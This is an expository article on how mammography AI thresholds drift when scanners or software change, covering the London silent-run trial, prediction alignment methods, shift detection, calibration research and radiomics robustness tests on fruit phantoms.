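Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women from each of five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and kept 115,973 after exclusions. They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 2,001 women: 876 through the original screening, 336 between rounds and 789 at the next round. Counting the later cancers lowers every reader's measured sensitivity, because some were not visible on the original mammogram or had not yet developed.

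| | Network | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The network flagged about 210 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more women without cancer. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity. That margin is lenient for specificity, since a five-point loss would have doubled the number of healthy women recalled. The network did best with women attending their first screening, recalling 7.1% of them against the first reader's 11.8%. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screening, the network's AUROC was 0.978.

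The network also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, but a box covered the actual tumour in only 58% of those cases. Most of these early detections would not have led to a recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated cases from 45,602 women at two of the five services. With the network as second reader, 32.4% of interval cancers had at least one vote for recall, but the panels recalled only 8.8%, compared with 5.9% with two human readers. Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the network and 48.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

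### A threshold from 2016 in clinics from 2023

Google's team chose a separate operating point for each service. According to Warren and colleagues, the team used 10,000 cases from each centre and excluded those women from the later tests. It looked for the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity within limits on recalls and arbitration, and left the network unchanged. Google said it would do the same before introducing the system at any NHS centre.

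Two London services with 12 screening sites then ran the network on live patients between November 2023 and February 2024. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022), its output would not influence patient care. The system worked well technically, with a median time from mammogram to result of 18 minutes for the 9,266 women included, compared with about two days for the first human reader.

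But the initial thresholds, set using data from about 2016, were far too low. As a second reader, the network would have voted to recall 11.3% of women at service 1, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at service 2, where the first reader recalled 5.3%.

The network still ranked women well. Its breast-level AUROC, which treats each breast as a separate case, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, though the live figure is uncertain by about 0.02 either way because it is based on only 73 cancers. Both the pattern and the size of the shift match the earlier example of a scanner that adds 0.4 to every score. If healthy women's scores follow a normal distribution, they would have to rise by a little under 0.4 standard deviations to increase the false positive rate from 5.7%, as in the retrospective test, to about 11%.

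### What raised the recall rate

The network's recall rate already differed between machines in the retrospective test. It recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions (confidence interval 10.0 to 11.8%) and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on its older Lorad Selenia (6.1 to 6.4%). Only 4% of women in the test had been imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, so that machine would have had little influence on a threshold tuned to a similar mix of machines.

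Kelly and colleagues attribute part of the shift to the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions. If the London sites had switched to it completely by 2023, a recall rate of 10.9% would account for most of the shift they saw. But the comparison is between different women, and the services used different thresholds, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

Two mammography machines can give different pictures of the same breast. In *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) list reasons including the X-ray energy, the detector, the dose and above all the image processing. The machines record a far wider range of brightness than the eye can use, so the manufacturer's software compresses the range, sharpens edges and reduces noise. Manufacturers keep these methods secret, update them occasionally and offer several settings. Sharpening can make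 a harmless structure resemble a small calcification, one of the signs of cancer.

Kelly and colleagues found that performance was similar on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. The shift appeared between two Hologic models, so breaking results down by manufacturer would have missed it. Hologic machines produced 88.7% of the images used to train the network, but this did not prevent the problem on the brand's newer model.

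The researchers suspect two further causes. One is that human readers had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2. This widened the gap between the network and the readers, but it cannot have raised the network's recall rate, because the network never saw the readers' decisions. The other is case mix, since cancer was more common among women screened later in the live run than among those screened earlier. But fewer than 1% of the women overall had cancer, so even doubling that share would add less than a percentage point to the recall rate. A surge of first-time attenders would not be enough either, because the network had recalled only 7.1% of them in the older data. A change in the images is therefore the most plausible main cause, although the study did not measure each cause separately.

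### Resetting the threshold without diagnoses

After about two weeks the researchers reviewed the results. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. They set two limits:

- The network's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.
- The predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers.

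They then used the scores collected so far to raise each service's threshold, without changing the scores themselves. An alternative is software that automatically aligns a new machine's scores with the old ones.

| | Service 1, initial threshold | Service 1, revised | Service 2, initial threshold | Service 2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,358 | 1,862 | 2,320 | 3,726 |
| Network's recall rate | 11.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
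| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

At service 1, the network's recall rate was two points above the first readers' rate, exactly the most allowed. The gap was that small partly because the first readers recalled more women in the later weeks. Had their rate stayed at 3.8%, the gap would have been 2.9 points. At service 2, the gap exceeded the limit by 3.3 points and was still above it when the study ended. The first readers there recalled fewer women than before, which explains 0.6 points of the excess. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rest, since a recall rate measured on 3,726 women is uncertain by only about one point either way.

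The arbitration limit affected the two services differently because of their local rules. Service 1 arbitrates only disagreements, which made up 3.9% of cases in the retrospective data, so its limit was about 9.8%. The share of disagreements is the sum of the two recall rates minus twice the share of women whom both would recall, which was about 1.5% at this service, judging from Warren and colleagues' figures. On that estimate, the initial threshold would have sent about 12% of women to arbitration and the revised one about 8%, which is within the limit. Service 2 arbitrates every recall, which already meant about 12% of women, so its limit was about 30%, and even the initial threshold could not have reached that. Only the two-point gap constrained service 2, which missed it.

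Recall rates can be used to set the threshold only if the network still ranks women well by their likelihood of cancer and cancer is about as common as before. If a new machine had made tumours harder to see, raising the threshold would have brought the recall rate back to normal, but the network would have missed more cancers. The network's target recall rate also depends on the first readers, so if they recalled too few women, the target would be too low.

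A single threshold for each screening service may also be too coarse if its sites use different machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another company's software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three machines. A common threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machine but 5.0% from the Philips. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine. Separate thresholds reduced the share flagged across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7%, but still missed 8 of those 33 cancers. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

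Hospitals may also struggle to reset a threshold when they know they should. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service that used a different product, Mia, on 10,889 women. The vendor recommended recalibrating it first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from an earlier study at the same site. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers could not tell whether the increase was ordinary variation or came from a change in the mammography software. They had paused all changes to the machines during the study, which a screening service cannot do indefinitely.

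### Weekly noise and checks on subgroups

Recall rates at the London services varied substantially from week to week, for both the network and the human readers. Much of this variation would occur by chance. Service 1 screened roughly 400 women a week, of whom a first reader with a recall rate of 4.7% would recall about 19. Chance alone would move the weekly rate between about 2.6% and 6.8%, or two percentage points either way, which is as large as the limit itself. Service 1 found only 23 cancers in the whole run, about three a week, so a weekly detection rate is almost uninformative.

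Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google Research in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, count the discovery of the shift as a success of the live run. The early review caught it, but a seven-point gap is easy to detect. If the network's recall rate had risen only from 6.5% to 8%, service 1 would have had to screen about 2,000 women, which takes about five weeks, to detect the change reliably.

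Checking that the network works equally well for different groups of women takes far more data. In the retrospective test, 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. The network's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer, and the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five points.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that keeping the 95% confidence interval within five percentage points either way requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low, because screening finds about eight cancers per 1,000 women in these services. At that rate, finding 150 to 200 cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

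For a group that makes up a tenth of the women screened, the two London services together would need about two years to collect enough data by the researchers' estimate, or three to four years by the higher estimate. By then, some sites may have new machines or software. Kelly and colleagues suggest monitoring several measures over rolling periods of different lengths, and they want the NHS to record ethnicity more consistently. Rolling periods make the best use of scarce data, but a long one will mix results from before and after a change of scanner.

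### What eight weeks of silent running could not show

The live run could not show whether the network found cancers that human readers missed. No woman was recalled because the network had flagged her, and the researchers followed each woman for only three months, so a cancer that only the network detected would usually have counted as a false alarm. In the older data, the network flagged about 2.4 women per 1,000 whose cancers came to light later. At that rate, about 20 of the roughly 900 women it flagged in London who had no cancer diagnosis may have had cancer.

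The Scottish study recovered some of this information by having human readers look again at cases that Mia flagged but routine reading had cleared. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 1,000 women in the study. This is quicker than waiting for the next screening round, but it still misses cancers that the reviewers dismiss.

The silent run in the London clinics also left out readers' reactions, because nobody had to respond to the network's advice. Warren and colleagues found that panels overruled the network on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom had interval or next-round cancers. In three-quarters of the 93 cases, the panel could compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the network does not use. Panels also correctly overruled many of the network's false alarms. Changing the threshold alters how many doubtful cases a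 panel sees, and perhaps how much its members trust the network.

Eight weeks is also too short to show how long a revised threshold remains suitable, and the researchers had only about four weeks of data after the change. They leave open how often a service should reset it. The live run included too few cancers to measure accuracy precisely, and it could not measure the effect on the clinics that examine recalled women.

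A randomised trial called EDITH, which should answer some of these questions, has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). According to its ISRCTN entry, the trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, randomise whole clinic days among three arms and randomly allocate one AI tool to each centre. Its main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and the University of Warwick team plans to follow women for four years after their screening episode closes, long enough to count interval cancers. Human arbitration panels make the final decisions, so if a new scanner raised a centre's AI scores, the extra flags would add to the panels' work before they led to any extra recalls.

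## Correcting mammography scores for a new scanner without diagnoses

The London screening services reset their thresholds by comparing the network's recall rate with that of human readers. Software can make a similar correction from the model's scores alone. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It is "unsupervised" because it needs no diagnoses. If a new machine images the same kind of women as the old one, the scores from both machines should have the same distribution, so UPA treats any difference as the machine's effect and removes it.

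The paper lists Kheiron Medical Technologies first among its authors' affiliations. This London company developed Mia, the product in the Scottish study. A company whose customers own many kinds of machine would benefit from a correction that needs no diagnoses. The researchers published the model's anonymised scores, so others can repeat the alignment, but the mammograms came under commercial licences.

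### Matching two sets of scores

UPA has three steps:

1. Run the unchanged model on a reference set of scans from the old machine and an alignment set from the new one, and work out the cumulative distribution of each set of scores.
2. Match each score in the alignment set to the score at the same rank in the reference set, and join the matched pairs with straight lines.
3. Use the resulting curve to convert every later score from the new machine.

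Let F_new(s) be the share of scans on the new machine that score s or less, and let F_ref be the same function for the old machine. The converted score is

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

where F_ref⁻¹ turns a share back into a score. Image-processing software has long used the same procedure, called histogram matching, to standardise the brightness of pictures.

Here is an example with five scans from each machine, sorted by score:

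| Rank | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.45 is the third-lowest of five on the new machine, so F_new(0.45) = 0.6. The third-lowest score on the old machine is 0.20, so 0.45 becomes 0.20. If a later scan scores 0.55 on the new machine, halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest scores there, its score becomes 0.30, halfway between 0.20 and 0.40.

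If the threshold for recall is 0.35, the model flags two of the five scans on the old machine and three on the new one. After alignment it flags two on both. A hospital could get the same result by instead raising the new machine's threshold to 0.60, the score that UPA converts to 0.35. But alignment corrects the whole scale rather than a single point, which matters if doctors read the score as a measure of how suspicious a scan is.

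The conversion keeps scans from the same machine in the same order, so the AUROC on that machine stays the same. UPA therefore cannot help a model that has become worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

### Three unseen scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on 12,285 British screening cases, chosen so that 22.7% of the images showed cancer. They set its threshold where sensitivity equaled specificity on a reference set of 3,221 cases from Hologic machines, then tested it on images from three other manufacturers' machines. In each test, they randomly drew 1,000 cases to fit the alignment and 2,500 others to measure the result, and they repeated this 500 times.

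The table shows Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| Machine | Country | Cases | Youden's index before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Scanner C (Siemens) | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Scanner D (GE) | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The researchers report that the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted substantially on scanners B, C and D, and that UPA largely restored it. Measured by the index, UPA greatly improved the model's performance on scanner B but seems to have had no effect on C and D, because the index does not reflect the change in balance there.

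For example, suppose healthy images' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and scores for images with cancer follow the same distribution shifted up by 1.8, which gives an AUROC of about 0.90. The balanced threshold is 0.9, where sensitivity and specificity are both 82% and Youden's index is 0.63. If a new machine raises every score by 0.3 and the threshold stays the same, sensitivity rises to 88% and specificity falls to 73%. Youden's index falls only to 0.61, but the model flags about 50% more healthy images. For the index to fall to 0.295, as it did on scanner B, the scores would have to shift by about 1.4 standard deviations, more than three times the offset that would explain the London recall rates.

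In a second test, the researchers used small patches of stained tissue from five hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue differently, which changes its colour under the microscope. The researchers trained the network on data from three hospitals and tested it on the other two. Youden's index barely changed, from 0.868 and 0.859 before alignment to 0.864 and 0.863 after, but alignment again improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Half of the patches in every set showed cancer, so the prevalence was equal by design, as UPA requires.

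In the published reviews of *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, one reviewer argued that a network trained on one manufacturer's images would rank patients worse on another's, and that matching scores could not fix this. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that their network's AUROC was about 0.89 on all four scanners. The reviewer also asked how they could separate the scanner's effect from the country's, since all the scanner B images came from Hungary. They could not, but they pointed out that UPA still restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

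The reviewer's first objection holds for some models. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* compared five network designs on mammograms from four countries and found that AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when a network moved to a new setting. With specificity held at 95%, sensitivity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. UPA would not improve how well such a network ranks patients. A hospital therefore needs some diagnoses, from its own patients or from another site with the same machine, to check that the model still ranks patients well on the new machine.

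### How many scans, and how quickly

Roschewitz and colleagues found that 250 cases (1,000 images) from the new machine were enough to restore the balance, and that results were stable with 500 cases from the new machine and 1,000 from the old. They note that many screening sites see 500 women within days.

A breast screening service would probably need a larger alignment set, because its threshold is much higher. In the tests, the model flagged nearly a fifth of healthy images, so the alignment set contained plenty of scores near the threshold. A service that recalls 5% of women would have only about 12 women above the threshold in a sample of 250. If it aligned one score per woman, chance could put the recall rate between about 2.3% and 7.7%. Keeping the rate within one percentage point of 5% would take about 1,800 women, which the smaller London service screens in four to five weeks. Alignment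 also worked at a threshold that gave 90% specificity, but that threshold still flags one healthy image in ten.

UPA handles each machine separately, so a service can retire one scanner, add another or update the software on a third without disturbing the rest. The researchers simulated all three events with 250 cases a week, and up to 500 when a second scanner was running. Each week they refitted the alignment for each machine on its previous two weeks of scans. When a new scanner gradually replaced or joined the old one, alignment preserved the model's balance between sensitivity and specificity, which drifted without correction.

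To imitate a software update, they sharpened the images from the Hologic machine from a certain week onwards. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted abruptly, but UPA soon restored it. The rolling window implies a short delay, because in the first week after an update the alignment uses only old images, and in the second it uses a mixture of old and new. A service that knows the date of the update could shorten this delay by discarding the older images.

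Real updates can more than double the recall rate. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK regional programme that tried a commercial product at the vendor's threshold and got a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration lowered this to 13.0%. The manufacturer of the mammography machines then upgraded their software, and the rate roughly tripled, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. The 13.0% matches the rate in the earlier Scottish study of Mia, Kheiron's product.

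Alignment can also preserve a model's faults. The model's calibration error was 0.13 on the reference set. On a new scanner, it was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 after. UPA had restored the old scale, but scores on that scale were poor estimates of risk, with an average error five times the 2.5% share of reference images that showed cancer. Nearly a quarter of the network's training images showed cancer, which probably made its probabilities too high.

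### When disease becomes more common

UPA makes the share of high scores on the new scanner equal to the share on the old one. If more of the new patients are ill, this is a mistake, because the extra high scores are correct.

The earlier example of a scanner that adds 0.4 to every score also shows the size of this mistake. On the old scanner, the threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of healthy patients and 64% of sick ones, or 5.6% of everyone if 1% are sick. Suppose the hospital now uses the same model on the same machine for women whose doctors have referred them with a lump, 10% of whom have cancer. The scores need no correction. The table shows how UPA would affect the results for 10,000 of these women if the hospital kept the screening patients as the reference.

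| | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 1,095 | 564 |
| Cancers flagged | 640 | 430 |
| Healthy women flagged | 455 | 134 |

UPA in effect raises the threshold from 1.64 to about 2.18 to bring the share flagged back to 5.6%. The model then misses 210 more cancers, and the hospital would see only a normal-looking recall rate.

The harm depends on how common the disease is. If cancer increased from 1% to 2% of women, the threshold would rise only to about 1.70 and sensitivity would fall from 64% to 62%. UPA is therefore fairly safe in screening, where nearly all the scores come from healthy women, but risky in a clinic or ward where many patients are ill. It can also be risky within one hospital if staff send the more worrying cases to the newer scanner, because aligning each machine's scores separately then erases a real difference between the patients.

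Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using UPA when the prevalence may have changed. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, they suggest resampling the reference set to match it. In the example, a reference set in which 10% of women had cancer would have the same distribution of scores as the referred women, so alignment would not change the scores. When they simulated a change in prevalence alone on the tissue images, alignment altered the scores more as the prevalence changed more. A large correction can therefore be a sign that the prevalence has changed, but a new scanner also produces one, so the hospital can't tell the cause from the size of the correction.

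An independent test shows the failure on real images from new scanners. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained networks to recognise dividing cells on slides of breast cancer. Their data came from 150 patients and three slide scanners, and included 1,721 dividing cells and 2,714 cells that only looked similar. They held out one scanner at a time. They trained large networks, then trained small, fast ones to imitate them.

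The small networks ranked cells well on the unseen scanner, but their thresholds no longer fitted. To correct this, Gao and colleagues added one constant to every log-odds from a small network, chosen to make it agree best with the large network on unlabelled cells from the new scanner. They compared this with keeping the old threshold and with flagging the same share of cells as on the old scanners, which is equivalent to UPA at a single threshold. The table shows how far each alternative fell below the correction in F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cells that are truly dividing and runs from 0 to 1.

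| Share of dividing cells on the new scanner | Small network | Old threshold | Old share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% on average (unchanged) | ResNet-18 | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −0.036 | −0.019 |
| 20% | ResNet-18 | −0.038 | −0.080 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −0.014 | −0.078 |
| 60% | ResNet-18 | −0.048 | −0.061 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −0.051 | −0.083 |

Flagging the same share of cells as before was clearly better than doing nothing when the share of dividing cells stayed the same. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, it was worse than doing nothing in all four comparisons. The resampling changed the mix of cells but not their appearance, and the data cover one organ and three scanners, so the sizes of these losses may not carry over to mammography. But their direction follows from the method, which keeps the flagged share fixed even when the share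 of dividing cells changes.

Gao and colleagues' correction avoids the problem because the large network estimates how many cells are dividing. However, the large network must itself be reliable on the new scanner. One of the four they tried had a poor threshold, which the small network inherited.

The opposite mistake, attributing a scanner's effect to a change in prevalence, is at least as harmful. Black box shift estimation calculates a new prevalence from the share of patients flagged, and relies on the disease looking the same as before. On one unseen scanner, a small network (ResNet-18) flagged 21% of cells when 35% were dividing. From that low share, black box shift estimation and two related methods put the prevalence at between 4% and 9%. Correcting the scores with these wrong estimates lowered the network's F1, averaged over the three scanners, from about 0.72 to between 0.52 and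 0.55.

### Telling a new scanner from more disease

A hospital whose scores rise has to know the cause before it corrects them. The framework for automatic shift identification by Roschewitz and colleagues, released in 2024 and published at a medical imaging conference in 2025, aims to find that cause. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the model's outputs and maximum mean discrepancy to compare image features.

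If either test detects a difference, the software resamples the reference set to the estimated new prevalence, as described earlier, and tests again. There are three possible conclusions:

- If the image features no longer differ, only the prevalence has changed.
- If the features still differ but a difference in the outputs has disappeared, both the images and the prevalence have changed.
- In all other cases, only the images have changed.

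The researchers tested the framework on pneumonia in two chest X-ray collections, breast density in American mammograms from six scanners, and diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from three collections. They created shifts by changing the share of patients with the condition, the share of women or the mix of scanners in the test images. They drew each set of images 200 times and counted how often the framework identified the right cause.

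The framework correctly identified a change in prevalence 85% of the time on average with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified a change of scanner or source 89% of the time with 500 images (250 examinations for mammography). Combined changes of scanner and prevalence were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the framework identified them every time in the retina photographs, but only 77% of the time in the Spanish chest X-rays and 79% in the mammograms.

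The figures that Roschewitz and colleagues gave their reviewers show why it takes two tests. They are detection rates for 1,000 Spanish chest X-rays:

| What changed | Test on outputs | Test on image features |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

Using both tests together detected nearly all the changes. The false alarm rate was close to the expected 5%, though a little higher in the mammograms. The features came from a network trained on ordinary photographs without labels. This training suits the purpose because its features also reflect the scanner and the patient's sex, whereas a network trained to find pneumonia keeps mostly what helps with that task.

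These results probably overstate how well the framework works when a new scanner moves the scores a lot, which is when a hospital needs UPA. The output test missed most of the scanner changes in the mammograms, so many of those changes can hardly have moved the scores. When the outputs do not differ, the framework does not infer a change in prevalence and easily reaches the right answer. With a large shift in the scores, its estimate of prevalence will be wrong, as it was for the dividing cells.

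The scanner that adds 0.4 to every score is such a case. From the share of patients flagged, the software would estimate that 11% of patients were sick instead of 1%, and resample the reference set to match. The new scores would still differ from the resampled ones, but their cumulative distributions would be at most 11 percentage points apart. With 250 new scans and 2,000 reference scans, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 9 points to reach p < 0.05. The test would therefore sometimes miss the difference, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that disease had become more common too.

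The framework also can't separate a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images. If the new patients are older, their higher scores should stay, because older women have more cancer. The researchers suggest monitoring recorded facts such as age and sex alongside the images. One reviewer noted that they hadn't tested whether knowing the type of shift leads to a better correction. The researchers repeated their warning that a wrong correction can do damage, which Gao and colleagues' results support, but the paper includes no experiment in which they identify a shift and then correct for it.

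A difference in image features may also leave a model's outputs unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two public chest X-ray networks without changing any output. A test on the features detected the change in all six such experiments, and a test on the outputs in none. They also applied 30 kinds of image change, such as blur and lower contrast. The feature test detected 97% of them and the output test 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best indicated how much the accuracy of the probabilities had worsened. Neither network ranked patients as well on these X-rays as the researchers had required in advance, so the exact figures are weak evidence about clinical products. The experiment suggests that hospitals could use the features to find the cause of a shift and the outputs to judge whether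 it needs correcting.

Often the hospital knows the cause of a shift in scores because it bought the scanner. It can then fit an alignment before the scanner goes into routine use, provided that the scanner will be used on the same kind of patients. Software updates are harder to spot. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. They also note that regulators strictly control changes to approved medical devices, so a manufacturer would have to agree on any automatic adjustment with them in advance.

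### Calibration prepared before the scanner changes

UPA needs scans from the new machine. Other methods are meant to keep a model's probabilities reliable before anyone knows what the next machine will be. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks to compare these methods, but not UPA, on eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on new mammography machines, chest X-rays from a second hospital, eye disease in photographs from other countries, and tissue stained at other hospitals.

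The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by one number, T, chosen on data from the original source. A T above 1 makes all predictions less confident. Temperature scaling can't undo a constant offset, such as the 0.8 that the scanner in the earlier example adds to every patient's log-odds, because the T needed to correct it differs between patients. Restoring the right value takes a T of 0.83 for a patient whose log-odds should be −4.6, and 1.8 for a patient whose log-odds should be +1.

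The most effective addition was a small number of photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, which the researchers mixed into the data used to choose T and labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. This leads the method to choose a T that makes the model less confident on unfamiliar images. Adding the photographs improved calibration on the new data across all eight tasks, even though they had nothing to do with mammograms or retinas. About one photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well. With the photographs included, the choice among the more elaborate methods made no significant difference.

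Calibration often got worse on the original source, including for the chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue, so a hospital that never changes its scanner could be worse off. Another method adjusts T for each image according to how unusual the image is for the network. It helped considerably on breast density and hardly at all on chest X-rays, and it made the results on tissue worse in some combinations.

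Starting from a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch also improved calibration on new data in every setting, as did averaging the predictions of three networks. But using the texture photographs with these averaged networks often did harm, including on breast density, retina photographs and tissue. The best procedure was to calibrate each network separately with ordinary temperature scaling and then average their predictions.

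A few diagnoses from the new scanner can improve calibration more than methods that use none. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined networks that classify images of blood cells. On a new scanner the calibration error was 0.348, and temperature scaling fitted on the old scanner lowered it only to 0.315. The network had been almost perfectly calibrated on the old scanner, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and barely changed the scores. Fitting the temperature with labels for all the new images lowered the error to 0.074, and fitting it with 32 labelled images gave an error within 0.02 of that.

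An expert can label 32 blood cells in minutes, but labelling a mammogram requires a biopsy or years of follow-up without cancer. A random sample of 32 women would also usually include no cancers at the rate in the NHS services.

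## Image measurements that change with protocol, software and outlining

Aligning scores, as in mammography, corrects what comes out of a model. In radiomics, researchers can also correct what goes in, because the model receives a list of named measurements of a lesion instead of an image. Those measurements take four steps to produce a risk:

1. A scanner records the lesion, and its software turns the signal into an image.
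2. A person, often with help from a program, draws an outline around the lesion.
3. Software computes features, which are numbers describing the area inside the outline.
4. A classifier turns some of the features into a risk.

Shape features, such as the longest diameter, depend only on the outline. First-order features, such as average brightness, summarise brightness values regardless of where in the lesion they occur. Texture features describe how brightness varies between neighbouring points. PyRadiomics, a free program used in several of the studies below, computes 107 features from the original image, and adding features from filtered copies can bring the total above 1,300.

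Step 1 can change a measurement even when the patient has not changed, as a simplified texture feature shows. By default, PyRadiomics groups brightness into levels 25 units wide, and the feature called contrast is the average squared difference in level between neighbours. In a row of points that alternates between 100 and 150, the levels are 4 and 6, so the contrast is 4. Ordinary MRI brightness has no fixed unit. If another scanner doubles every value, the levels become 8 and 12 and the contrast becomes 16. The longest diameter does not change, but it would if another person drew the outline differently.

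### Sixteen fruits and five MRI sequences

To separate these effects, researchers need a phantom, an object that stays the same from scan to scan. In *Impact of rescanning and repositioning on radiomic features employing a multi-object phantom*, Bernatz, Zhdanovich and colleagues (2021) used four apples, four limes, four kiwis and four onions. They scanned them twice in one MRI machine with each of five sequences, the settings that determine which properties of tissue look bright. One reader outlined every object twice, a month apart, and a second reader also outlined them.

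The group kept the features whose values agreed closely between scans and between outlines. Of 106 features, 84 passed with a T2 map and 59 with a FLAIR sequence, but fewer than 30 with each of the other three sequences. A T2 map records a physical quantity, which probably explains why more features passed with it. Only eight features passed with all five sequences. Seven describe size or shape, such as the longest diameter, and one describes texture. Agreement was excellent for at least 97% of features when one person repeated the outlines, but for only 81 to 89% when two different people drew them.

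Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, then used the fruit to test classifiers. They trained boosted decision trees to name the kind of fruit, using either the eight stable features or all 107. They changed the sequence between training and testing, rotated the fruit by 90 degrees, or outlined only the middle half of each one. Their summary reports that models with the eight features kept F1 scores above 0.85, while models with all features lost about 40% of their performance when the protocol changed. The detailed results vary more:

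| Training images | Test images | F1, eight features | F1, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 map only | Other sequences | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| All five sequences | Rotated fruit | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All five sequences | Middle half outlined | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| HASTE sequence only | All sequences, rotated or partly outlined | 0.30–0.41 | not given |

Random guessing among four kinds of fruit would score about 0.25, so the model with all features had learned almost nothing that carried over from the T2 map to other sequences. The eight features clearly helped with that transfer, but they gave no advantage on rotated fruit when the training images covered all five sequences. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that the choice of features matters more than the variety of the training data. Variety also helped by itself, as the average loss with the eight features fell from 31% after training on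 one sequence to 11% after training on four.

The partial outlines harmed the eight features most, which makes sense because seven of them measure size or shape, and an outline around half an apple gives the wrong size. The features were selected in a study where both readers outlined the middle of each fruit, so they were stable across scanner settings and between readers following the same outlining rule, but not when the rule changed. Khan and colleagues raised F1 on partial outlines from 0.63 to 0.72 by including several kinds of outline and rotation in the training data. Calibration also improved, although the paper gives two different sets of figures for the improvement.

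### What fruit can stand for

Fruit is useful for testing image measurements because an apple stays the same between scans, so any change in its features comes from the scan or the outline. A patient's tumour may have grown between two scans, and researchers can't scan a patient dozens of times to separate growth from the effects of scanning and outlining.

The experiment is much weaker as a test of diagnosis. The same sixteen fruits appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could succeed by memorizing each fruit's size. The kinds of fruit are also easy to tell apart. Of the 530 combinations of feature and sequence in Bernatz and colleagues' study, 478 separated a particular apple from a particular lime, but only 64 separated two of the kiwis. Telling benign from malignant lesions in the same organ may be more like telling the two kiwis apart.

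Fruit also lies still, and the group scanned it twice in a row on one machine. Features repeat less well in people. *Test–Retest Data for the Assessment of Breast MRI Radiomic Feature Repeatability* cites a study in which agreement between repeated scans, where 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.96 for a phantom and 0.85 for the brains of healthy volunteers.

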